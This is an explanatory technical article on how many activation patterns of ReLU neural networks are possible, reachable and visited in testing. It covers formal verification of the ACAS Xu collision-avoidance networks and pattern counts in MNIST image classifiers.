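# How much of a neural network's state space inference visits, and what this means for testing

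## Possible, reachable and visited states of a network

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. It might turn the positions of two aircraft into a manoeuvre, the pixels of a photograph into a label, or a passage of text into a guess at the next word. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the constants in that arithmetic, often billions of them, by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Reading a trained network's code is therefore of very little help in predicting what it will do with a new input, and developers learn about its behaviour mainly by running it on test inputs.

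One doubt about this practice is that the network might fail in a state that testing never reaches. Many of the arithmetic steps work like a switch, on for some inputs and off for others, and N switches have 2^N joint settings. Even for a small language model, that number has tens of thousands of digits, so no amount of testing could reach more than a tiny fraction of the settings. The usual reply, often based on a different count, is that most settings never come up, and that what matters to users is how often the network fails on the inputs it receives.

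### Neurons, layers and forward passes

A network is made of neurons, also called units. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a separate constant (a weight), adds up the products and another constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases. Neurons that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A forward pass is one complete computation from the network's input to its output.

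The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function that makes counting easiest. The neuron outputs the sum s if s is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(s) = max(0, s). In *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) call such a neuron active when its output is positive and inactive when it is zero; "on" and "off" mean the same. Without the bend at zero, any number of layers would reduce to a single linear formula.

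Language models apply this machinery to text. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in the text, the network uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Each position counts as one forward pass, so a passage of 1,000 tokens counts as 1,000 passes, even when the hardware processes many positions at once.

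### Three neurons and two inputs

An activation pattern lists which neurons are on and which are off for one input. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, use the term for every possible on/off list, whereas Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, use it only for lists that some input produces. The wider sense is more useful because it lets us ask how many patterns no input produces.

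Huchette and colleagues work through a single layer of three ReLU neurons, α, β and γ, with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The three sums are:

- α: 2.3x₁ − 1.9x₂ + 0.6
- β: −0.9x₁ − 0.7x₂ + 4.8
- γ: 3x₂ − 5

Three neurons, each on or off, have 2³ = 8 possible patterns. A pattern is reachable if at least one allowed input produces it, and visited if someone has run an input that produces it. Suppose a tester runs the four inputs (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (6, 0). At (0, 0) the sums are 0.6, 4.8 and −5, so α and β are on and γ is off. At (1, 1) the sums are 1.0, 3.2 and −2, which give the same pattern. The other two inputs each produce a new one.

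| α | β | γ | An input that produces the pattern | Visited by the four tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | off | (0, 0) | yes, twice |
| off | on | on | (0, 2) | yes |
| on | off | off | (6, 0) | yes |
| off | on | off | (−1, 0) | no |
| on | off | on | (6, 2) | no |
| on | on | on | (2, 2) | no |
| off | off | on | (0, 10) | no |
| off | off | off | none | no |

The last row is empty because no input turns α, β and γ all off. γ is off only if x₂ is at most 5/3. With x₂ that small, β is off only if x₁ is above about 4.0, and α is off only if x₁ is below about 1.1. That leaves 7 of the 8 possible patterns reachable, and 3 of those are visited.

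The 7 comes from the way three lines divide a plane. Each neuron switches along the straight line in the plane of inputs where its sum is exactly zero, and the three lines cut the plane into activation regions, each the set of all inputs that share one pattern. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, count the regions by adding one line at a time. The empty plane is one region, and the first line adds one. The second line is split into two parts where it crosses the first, and each part cuts an existing region in two, so it adds two. The third crosses both earlier lines and adds three, for a total of 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7. This count assumes the lines are in general position, meaning that no two are parallel and no three meet in one point. Three parallel lines would make only 4 regions, and three lines through a single point would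 make 6.

We treat the pattern as the state because the network computes a single linear formula within each region. But one test doesn't necessarily show how every input in a region will fare. Suppose a final layer adds up the three outputs, and anything above 5 counts as a failure. Then (0, 0) gives 5.4 and fails, while (1, 1) gives 4.2 and passes, even though both have the same pattern. Visiting a pattern therefore means only that a tester has tried at least one input from its region. The four tests also switch every neuron on at least once, so they already achieve full neuron coverage, which is a cruder measure.

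Because the definition of reachable counts only allowed inputs, restricting those inputs can reduce the number of reachable patterns without any change to the weights. If the two inputs can only take values between 0 and 1, then γ is always off and β is always on, and the number of reachable patterns drops from 7 to 2.

In a network of any size, each forward pass produces one pattern, so the number of visited patterns never exceeds the number of forward passes. The four tests here visited three patterns.

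### One layer of any size

For m neurons in one layer with n inputs, each neuron's boundary is a flat surface of one dimension less than the input space (a line in the plane, a plane in three dimensions). If these surfaces are in general position and every input is allowed, the number of reachable patterns is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. For m = 3 and n = 2 this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The result goes back to the mathematician Thomas Zaslavsky in 1975, and *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) adds that surfaces attain this maximum only when they are in general position. Pascanu and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small change to the weights is enough to bring that about.

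Hanin and Rolnick give the sum as 2^m when there are no more neurons than inputs (m ≤ n), so every possible pattern is reachable. When there are far more neurons than inputs, they give it as about m^n/n!, which grows much more slowly than 2^m. A layer of 100 neurons with two inputs has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible patterns, of which 5,051 are reachable (the approximation gives 5,000). If the same 100 neurons take the 784 pixels of a small greyscale picture as input, all of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns are reachable. The share of possible patterns that are reachable therefore depends first on the number of inputs.

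Adding layers rules out more combinations. Huchette and colleagues give a second example, with two inputs and two layers of two neurons each. Each layer on its own can produce all four of its patterns, but only 10 of the 16 combinations occur. For instance, when both neurons in the first layer are off, the second layer receives two zeros whatever the input was, so only one pattern is possible there. The boundaries of later layers bend where they cross those of earlier layers. General bounds for deep networks, which matter for the image classifiers whose patterns researchers have counted, are harder to derive.

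Counting the reachable patterns of an actual trained network is usually infeasible. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which means that no method can do it in reasonable time for every network unless a widely held conjecture is false. Under similar assumptions, no method can even estimate the count to within an exponential factor in reasonable time for every network with two or more hidden layers. Checking whether one given pattern is reachable is quick. Stargalla and colleagues also found six different definitions of a region in the literature, so two published counts may differ only because they use different definitions. For one network of six neurons, the total is 7 if every reachable pattern counts, 5 if only regions with some area count, and 3 if neighbouring regions with the same output formula are merged.

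People often compare the number of possible patterns with the number of forward passes, because the first is easy to count and the second is easy to bound. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, small by current standards, with 28 layers of 8,960 such neurons, or 250,880 in total. These neurons have about 10^75,500 possible patterns. Processing a trillion tokens a day for a hundred years would take fewer than 10^17 forward passes. The visited share of the possible patterns is therefore practically zero, and would remain so with a billion times as many passes. But these two numbers give no indication of what share of the reachable patterns is visited.

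### Other things that can count as the state

Some writers use "state" to mean the exact numbers inside the network. Computers store these with finite precision, so the number of states is still finite, but much larger. If each of the three neurons holds a 16-bit number, there are 2^48 possible states (about 2.8 × 10¹⁴), compared with 8 patterns. Two 16-bit inputs can produce at most 2^32 of these states. Under this definition, the four tests visit four states instead of three, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same pattern but different values.

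Language models also seem to reach a different state for each different prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard language model, two different prompts lead, with probability one, to different internal values at the last token. The proof assumes ideal real numbers and smooth activation functions, so it does not strictly cover models on real hardware. The researchers therefore also searched for matches among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model they tried, including models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits. These prompts are a tiny sample of all possible prompts, but even the nearest pairs were much further apart than the threshold for a match. If a state is defined by these internal values, the number of visited states equals the number of different prompts run, and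 a tester cannot generalise from one prompt to another on the grounds that they share a state.

One can also define the state as the whole prompt and ignore the network's internals. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) does this. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens (the longest input the model accepts), there are about T^K possible prompts. The paper's toy model, with two tokens and a window of three, has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the paper puts the number of combinations of a full prompt and a next token at about 10^9632, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) proposes counting only the meaningful ones, because few words can sensibly follow any given word. The total would be far smaller but still unmanageable,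 since a hundred sensible continuations at each of GPT-3's 2,048 positions would give about 10^4096 prompts.

The number of possible prompts also limits how many patterns a model can reach, because the pattern at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The model of Lomeli and colleagues has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and was trained on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. That allows about 10^41,800 prompts, compared with 10^75,500 possible patterns. All but a tiny fraction of the possible patterns are therefore unreachable at that length, whatever the weights are, so no failure can occur in them.

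A conversation is a sequence of prompts. Each new token, whether from the user or the model, makes the prompt one token longer, so a conversation of 5,000 tokens passes through 5,000 prompt states. Once the conversation is longer than the context window, the oldest tokens drop out. There are then more possible conversations than prompts, and two conversations with different beginnings can leave the model in the same prompt state.

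### Models whose neurons are never quite off

The on/off picture depends on the flat part of the ReLU, and many current language models use activation functions without a flat part. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models typically use one of two smooth functions, SiLU or GELU, and have no activations that are exactly zero. SiLU(s) is s/(1 + e^−s). For large positive sums it is close to s. For negative sums it dips slightly below zero, then approaches zero again as the sum becomes more negative. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model of Lomeli and colleagues, 94.8 percent of the values after the activation function were exactly zero with ReLU, and 0.0002 percent with SiLU. Part of the ReLU figure comes from dead neurons, whose weights have shrunk almost to nothing. Each neuron stuck at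 off halves the number of patterns the network could still reach. Developers switched to smooth functions for a modest gain in quality. In the like-for-like runs of *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), SiLU gave slightly higher accuracy than ReLU on test tasks and about the same prediction error on text.

With a smooth activation function, we have to choose what counts as "off". We can use the sign of a neuron's sum or whether its output is close enough to zero, and the two definitions don't always agree. If we replace ReLU with SiLU in the three-neuron layer, the same four tests still visit three patterns when we go by sign. They visit only two if "off" means an output between −0.1 and 0.1, because at (6, 0), β has a sum of −0.6 and an output of −0.21, which now counts as on.

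Engineers who want to skip unnecessary arithmetic choose thresholds by their effect on accuracy. The method in *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) sets the 40 to 50 percent of values nearest to zero to exactly zero, with little loss in accuracy. Szatkowski and colleagues keep just enough of the largest values in a layer to make up a chosen fraction of the total, and drop the rest. They then look for the largest share of values they can drop while the model retains 99 percent of its accuracy. These rules are sensible, but a pattern defined by them no longer determines a linear formula. In language models, even a ReLU pattern would not do so, because they also contain attention, which combines information from earlier positions in a way that is not linear. A pattern count for a smooth model is therefore hard to interpret without the rule used to decide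 which values are "off".

For any network in use, one can ask what share of its possible or reachable states is visited, and whether a small share makes testing weak. The three-neuron layer suggests that the size of the share does not settle the second question. If its inputs are restricted to values between 0 and 1, and a tester tries only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the tester visits one pattern, which is an eighth of the possible patterns and half of the reachable ones. If the inputs in use are spread evenly over the unit square, that pattern accounts for about 81 percent of them.

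## An aircraft collision-avoidance network small enough to check completely

If a network is small enough, engineers can prove that it meets a requirement for every input within stated limits, including inputs nobody has tested. This is called formal verification, and a standard test case for it is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains why the system has a neural-network version. Its developers first stored the advice in a table that maps sensor measurements to manoeuvres. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate it, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

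Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It passes these through six layers of 50 ReLU neurons each and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

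With 300 neurons, each network has 2^300 possible patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Far fewer are reachable because the networks have only five inputs. If we treat all 300 neurons as a single layer, Hanin and Rolnick's approximation gives 300^5/5!, or about 2 × 10^10, reachable patterns. This is a heuristic, because the real networks have six layers and every input has a limited range.

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) counts every region inside a square of inputs for two tiny trained networks, which allows a rough check of the estimate. The network with a single layer of 20 neurons had 91 regions, compared with an estimate of 200. The network with two layers, of 10 and 5 neurons, had 41, compared with an estimate of about 113. The estimate was two to three times too high, at least partly because it includes regions outside the square.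 If it is even roughly right for ACAS Xu, only about one in 10^80 possible patterns is reachable.

Ordinary testing cannot cover even the reachable patterns. Katz and colleagues mention earlier certification work that used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if every encounter took 100 forward passes through the same network, and every pass reached a new region, the tests would visit less than 1 percent of the estimated regions.

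### Covering every input without running each one

The three-neuron layer used earlier can show how a verifier works. Its sums are 2.3x₁ − 1.9x₂ + 0.6 for α, −0.9x₁ − 0.7x₂ + 4.8 for β, and 3x₂ − 5 for γ, and the network's output is the total of the three neurons' outputs. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 7.

1. Discard patterns that no allowed input can produce. γ's sum is at most −2, which rules out all four patterns with γ on at once, and β's sum is at least 3.2, which rules out two more.
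2. Fix one of the two remaining patterns. With α and β on, the output is 1.4x₁ − 2.6x₂ + 5.4.
3. Find the highest value of this formula within the region. Linear programming, a standard method, does this for any number of inputs. Here the answer is 6.8, at (1, 0), so the whole region meets the requirement.
4. Cross into the next region. Beyond the line where α's sum is zero, α is off and the output is just β's sum, which reaches at most about 4.6.

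There are no more regions, so solving two linear problems has checked infinitely many inputs. If the limit had been 5 instead of 7, step 3 would have produced a counterexample, the input (1, 0).

Xu and colleagues apply the same procedure to deep networks. Their program starts in one region, flips one neuron at a time, and uses linear programming to check whether any input produces the new pattern. The boundaries of later layers depend on which earlier neurons are on, so the program goes through the first layer's regions, subdivides each by the second layer's boundaries, and continues layer by layer. It ignores neurons whose boundaries don't pass through the part of the input space under study. The researchers prove that the program eventually visits every region in that part. At a thousand regions per second, visiting all 2 × 10^10 regions in the input space of one ACAS Xu network would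 take nearly eight months.

Other verifiers avoid listing regions by bounding many of them at once. In the example, α's output is at most 2.9 and β's is at most 4.8, so the total is at most 7.7 in both regions, whether α is on or off. This bound would prove a limit of 8, but it is too loose to prove a limit of 7 because α and β reach their highest values at different inputs. To prove the limit of 7, the verifier splits the problem in two and finds that the total is at most 6.8 with α on and 4.8 with α off. This approach, known as branch and bound, splits only where the bounds are too loose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, works this way.

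Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, also avoids splitting where possible. It treats each neuron's sum and output as two separate numbers, allows them to be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five repairs at that neuron. After splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often determined all the others. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The best of the other solvers solved three.

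### Ten safety properties

Katz and colleagues then wrote ten requirements, which they call properties, and looked for inputs that violate them. Each property consists of limits on the inputs and a condition on the scores.

| Property | Situation and requirement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | 45 | holds on 41, no answer on 4 |
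| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | violated on 35, holds on 1 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | holds on all |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never clear of conflict | 42 | holds on all |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | holds |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | holds |
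| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | violated |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | holds |

The violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real fault because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to copy, and the researchers planned to retrain it. But simulations had already revealed that discrepancy, so the main benefit of verification here was proving that certain failures do not exist, which no number of simulations could have done.

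The proofs needed far fewer splits than there are regions, partly because one split can deal with a great many regions and partly because each property restricts the inputs, often severely. For property 4, Reluplex made 23,940 splits across 42 networks, or 570 per network. Property 1 took about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computing.

### How common the violations are

Xu and colleagues checked properties 2, 3 and 4 on all 45 networks by moving from region to region. For properties 3 and 4, they identified each violating network after visiting just one of its regions. Katz and colleagues had proved both properties for 42 of the networks, so if both results are correct, the violations must be in the other three. Those three handle cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least another minute. "Clear of conflict"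 may well be the right advice in those cases, so these violations probably aren't faults.

For property 2, the program had to visit about 10,000 regions to identify most of the violating networks. That might suggest that the violations are rare, but they are not. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) estimated what share of the inputs allowed by property 2 violate it. An exact count didn't finish within 24 hours on any of the networks, so they developed an approximate method:

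- The program samples inputs at random and notes which ones violate the property. It cuts the set of allowed inputs in two so that each part contains about half of those violations, and keeps one part at random.
- It repeats this until the remaining part is small enough for an exact count. Doubling the count once for every cut gives an estimate for the whole set.
- The researchers reduce each estimate by about 1.4 percent and keep the lowest of 350. A single reduced estimate can still be too high, with a probability of at most 98.6 percent, but the probability that all 350 are too high is below 1 percent. The lowest estimate is therefore a reliable lower bound.

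Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper bound. On one network, the violation rate is between 2.35 and 5.22 percent. At 2.35 percent, a tester who picks allowed inputs at random needs about 43 tries on average to find a violation, and has less than a 1 percent chance of finding none in 200 tries. Marzari and colleagues report that property 2 fails on 34 of the 45 networks. For 32 of these, the lower bound is at least 0.1 percent, or one violation per 1,000 random tests on average. Random testing would therefore find most of these failures quickly, even though it visits only a tiny fraction of the regions. A program that moves between neighbouring regions probably takes longer, because it can spend a long time in an area without violations.

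But random testing can't show that a property holds, because no matter how many tests pass, violations may be too rare to have shown up. On one of the networks where property 2 holds, a verifier proved it in 85 seconds.

The violation rate also differs from the probability of failure in use. Property 2 applies when the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and flying at no more than 66 kilometres per hour, while the aircraft is flying slightly faster than the speed of sound at sea level. Such encounters are presumably rare, so a rate of 2.35 percent among them is a very poor guide to how often the network would violate the property in real traffic.

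### What a complete check leaves open

A complete check covers every input within the property's limits, but those limits can be narrow. Property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of the input space that property 7 covers. Property 7 allows the intruder to be in any direction, at any distance up to 60,760 feet, and includes a wide range of speeds. Reluplex ran out of time on property 7, which was tried on only one network.

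Someone also has to write the property as a formula. That is feasible for "never advise clear of conflict when the intruder is straight ahead", but much harder for a broad aim such as "give good advice". A verifier will not find a type of failure that nobody thought to describe, and the description can be wrong, as property 2 shows. Some properties are easy to write but hard to check. Proving that small changes to any input never change the scores much requires comparing two copies of the network, which Katz and colleagues managed only for small networks.

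Proving a property of the network does not by itself prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because that depends on a whole series of advisories, how both aircraft move, and the accuracy of the sensors. Katz and colleagues left for future work the question of whether following the advisories prevents collisions.

Verifiers can also give wrong answers. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, with checks that kept the error small but did not guarantee a correct answer. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the limit can appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that one competing team found that a rival tool, Marabou, could miss counterexamples in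 a set of image networks.

The ACAS Xu results also contradict each other. Katz and colleagues found violations of property 2 on 35 networks. Marzari and colleagues found them on 34, including one on which a separate verifier found none. Marzari and colleagues also state that property 3 holds on all 45 networks, but Xu and colleagues found violations of it. For a safety-critical system, it would make sense to require a second, independent verifier to confirm each proof.

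### Why larger networks are harder

Katz and colleagues prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A single forward pass is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but finding one can be as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each of several variables so that every clause in a list is true. A typical clause is "a or b or not c". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, it computes

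1 − max(0, 1 − s),

where s is the number of true parts in the clause. The result is 1 if at least one part is true, and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the results, so with n clauses, the output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. (Additional neurons make sure that inputs between 0 and 1 don't create false solutions.) A method that could quickly verify every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Marzari and colleagues show that counting all the violating inputs is #P-complete, which is generally considered harder still.

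These results concern the worst case, and the networks in the proof need an input for every variable in the puzzle. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, which limits how many regions a verifier might have to check. For one special type of network, Brix and colleagues describe a tool whose running time grows polynomially with the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed.

More inputs can make a smaller network hard to check. Xu and colleagues also tested a classifier of handwritten digits with just 60 neurons but 784 inputs, one per pixel. They looked for changes of at most 5 percent of the brightness range per pixel that would change the network's answer. For some images, the program found such a change in the first region it checked, but for others it went through more than 10,000 regions before finding one.

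The 2026 competition shows what size of network verifiers now attempt. Ladner and colleagues list 3,618 problems. The main ACAS Xu set has 186, with an average time limit of just under two minutes each, and two newer sets have 50 each. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases). The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, and the organisers set 18 problems for it. Even VGGNet16 is less than a tenth the size of the language model of Lomeli and colleagues. A proof about an image classifier may cover only one picture and small changes to its pixels.

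## Image classifiers whose activation patterns were counted

An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel as input and outputs a score for each label. Many of the counts below come from classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Each of these classifiers therefore has 784 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu, and nobody can list every region of a space that large. Researchers have instead derived limits on the number of regions, counted regions along lines and planes, and recorded which patterns real pictures produce.

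### How depth can multiply regions

Pascanu and colleagues showed that a deep network can have far more regions than a single layer with the same number of neurons. For a fixed number of input dimensions, the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, but only polynomially with the size of a single layer. This is because a layer can map several inputs to the same output, so any boundary in the next layer appears once for each of those inputs.

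A network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons per layer can double its number of regions with each layer. In the first layer, the neurons' sums are x and x − ½, and the next layer receives twice the first neuron's output minus four times the second's. This value rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. The first layer has one boundary, at x = ½. The second layer applies the same rule to the value it receives, which equals ½ at both x = ¼ and x = ¾, so it adds two boundaries. The third adds four. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in total, make 1,024 regions (leaving out single points), while one layer of 20 neurons with one input makes at most 21.

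Almost every output value occurs once in each of these 1,024 regions, so the regions don't amount to 1,024 separate behaviours. A tester who knew about the folding could work out the output for 1,024 inputs from a single test. Pascanu and colleagues note that the regions of deep networks are generally related in this way, and consider it an advantage. A network with so many independent regions would fit the quirks of its training examples and do badly on new ones.

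### The average number of regions

The folding network needs carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a network has on average if its weights and biases are random, as they are before training. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The weights come from a continuous distribution, and no two connections have to share a weight.
- The biases also vary continuously, even once all the other weights and biases are known.
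- A constant limits how steeply, on average, any neuron's sum changes as the input changes.
- Another constant limits how tightly the biases can cluster around any value.

For a network with N neurons and n inputs, the average number of regions per unit of volume, within any large enough cube of inputs, is then at most

(T × N)^n / n! if N ≥ n, and 2^N if N ≤ n.

T depends on the two constants. The number of layers does not appear in the formula, although it can affect T.

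The argument is easiest to follow with one input, where each region is an interval that ends where some neuron's sum crosses zero. The number of regions is therefore at most one more than the total number of crossings. For a neuron to cross many times, its sum must repeatedly swing up and down past its threshold. A random threshold will rarely lie within many small swings, so frequent crossings require large swings and therefore steep slopes. If slopes are moderate, each neuron crosses only a few times per unit of length, and the number of regions is roughly proportional to N. But in the folding network, the slope doubles with every layer. The value that reaches the tenth layer has a slope of 512, and one neuron there crosses its threshold 512 times.

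Hanin and Rolnick argue that training is unlikely to produce such steep slopes or such well-placed thresholds. But they have no proof that the two constants stay small during training, so this part of their argument depends on experiments. The theorem also leaves out convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier that reuses the same weights across the picture. They expect a similar result for these networks but hadn't checked the details.

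### Counts along lines and planes

In the first experiment, Hanin and Rolnick trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons (96 in total) on MNIST. They counted the regions along straight lines, each passing through the all-zero image and a randomly chosen digit. A line would cross about 96 regions if every neuron crossed its threshold about once, and the average count stayed close to that throughout training. The count rose slightly when they replaced some of the labels with random ones, which the network could fit only by memorising individual pictures.

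They also counted regions on planes through the zero point and two training pictures, for networks of several shapes. The count started near N²/2, where N is the number of neurons, dipped a little during training, and then recovered. For a network of 96 neurons, N²/2 is 4,608. They tested that figure on a network of the same shape but with only two inputs, trained to memorise random labels for random points. The count rose during training, but never to more than a small multiple of its starting value. When the network had too much to memorise, training failed instead.

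### Why low counts on a plane prove little about the whole space

The digit classifier's 96 neurons have 2^96 possible activation patterns, or about 8 × 10²⁸, so 4,608 regions looks like a tiny share. The theorem does not rule out any of these patterns, because its limit is also 2^96 when a network has fewer neurons than inputs, and this one has 784 inputs.

The low counts on lines and planes don't show how many patterns are reachable either, because they would be low even in a network that could reach every pattern. If all 96 neurons were in a single layer, all 2^96 patterns could be reachable, as in the earlier example of 100 neurons. Yet no straight line would pass through more than 97 regions, and no plane through more than 4,657.

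The limit starts to matter only when neurons clearly outnumber inputs. A single layer of 1,569 neurons with 784 inputs can still reach exactly half of its possible patterns. A million neurons have about 10^301,030 possible patterns, but with 784 inputs the theorem's formula gives only about 10^2,773 if we ignore T, or about 10^3,557 if T were 10. The number of possible pictures sets a tighter limit at this size. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are 256^784 pictures, or about 10^1,888. Nearly all the possible patterns are therefore unreachable, but there may still be far more reachable patterns than any test programme could cover.

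The method in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2020) can sometimes estimate how many patterns a particular trained network can reach, using repeated halving. The program picks a random group of neurons and keeps only the patterns in which, say, an even number of them are on, which removes about half. It adds more rules of this kind until no input produces a pattern that satisfies them all. If this typically takes r rules, there are roughly 2^r reachable patterns. The program repeats the process many times to compute a lower bound and the probability that the bound is correct. Serra and Ramalingam report that this is much faster than exact counting and gives values of a similar order of magnitude.

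Serra and Ramalingam also describe earlier work showing that a shallow network can have more regions than a deeper one as the number of inputs approaches the number of neurons. This happens because later layers can add few regions when few neurons in an earlier layer are active. The exponential growth that Pascanu and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to the number of regions in small image classifiers.

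Stargalla and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network with two or more hidden layers (layers between input and output) reduces to one linear formula. With one hidden layer, this is quick to check. For three of the six definitions of a region, counting the regions exactly needs only a manageable amount of memory, though it may take a long time. The hardness results concern the hardest networks, so they don't rule out good estimates for many trained classifiers.

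### Nearly every picture has its own pattern

We can count visited patterns without knowing how many are reachable. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, did so with a measure they call the redundancy ratio. If n inputs produce m different patterns, the ratio is

(n − m) / n.

The ratio is 0 if every input has its own pattern and close to 1 if many inputs share a few patterns. The four test inputs of the three-neuron layer produced three patterns, so their ratio is 0.25.

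He and colleagues measured the ratio for several standard types of network on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. It was almost zero except in very small networks, which have too few possible patterns to give each picture its own. A single layer of 10 neurons, for example, has only 1,024 possible patterns, so the ratio for MNIST's 60,000 training pictures must be at least 0.98. An untrained network also had a ratio of almost zero on MNIST, so training isn't needed to give the pictures different patterns.

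For a classifier of ordinary size, the number of visited patterns is roughly the number of different pictures anyone has run, so a tester learns almost nothing more by counting patterns than by counting pictures. A new picture will nearly always produce a pattern that never occurred in testing. Good MNIST classifiers still get about 99 percent of new pictures right, so unvisited patterns are not dangerous in themselves.

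One likely reason is that the new patterns resemble old ones. He and colleagues tried to identify digits from the on/off lists alone. They gave each picture the label most common among the pictures with the most similar patterns. This label was right 98.6 to 99.5 percent of the time for five large networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, with simpler networks, it was right only about 50 percent of the time, but the networks themselves were about as accurate.

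Random inputs gave a very different result. When He and colleagues fed them to networks with a single layer of 40 to 60 neurons trained on MNIST, the redundancy ratio was above 0.8, meaning that 10,000 inputs produce fewer than 2,000 distinct patterns. Their explanation is that training shrinks the regions around real pictures, while regions far from any real picture stay large. In support, they found that regions containing real digits tended to be narrower than those containing random inputs.

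But the random inputs were also much fainter than real pictures. He and colleagues drew them from a ball of radius 1 around the zero point. In 784 dimensions, nearly all the points in such a ball are about 1 from the centre, whereas a digit with 80 fully white pixels is about 9 from it. With inputs this faint, a neuron's bias may largely determine whether it is on, so many inputs would share a pattern for that reason alone. Random noise with realistic brightness might therefore produce more patterns.

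Random noise is a poor choice of test for an image classifier. A tester can run millions of noise inputs quickly, but these inputs may keep producing the same few activation patterns, and those patterns may never occur with real pictures. A low failure rate on noise is no evidence of a low failure rate on handwriting, and any failure that noise did reveal might be one that no user would encounter. Real pictures, or slightly altered ones, test the parts of the input space where the classifier will be used.

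### Partial patterns

If nearly every picture has its own pattern, a proof about one full pattern will cover few pictures. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) instead use partial patterns, which fix some neurons as on or off and leave the others free. In the three-neuron layer, the partial pattern "β on, γ off" covers two full patterns, one with α on and one with α off. Each free neuron doubles the number of full patterns covered, so a partial pattern with 100 free neurons covers 2^100, although many of these may be unreachable.

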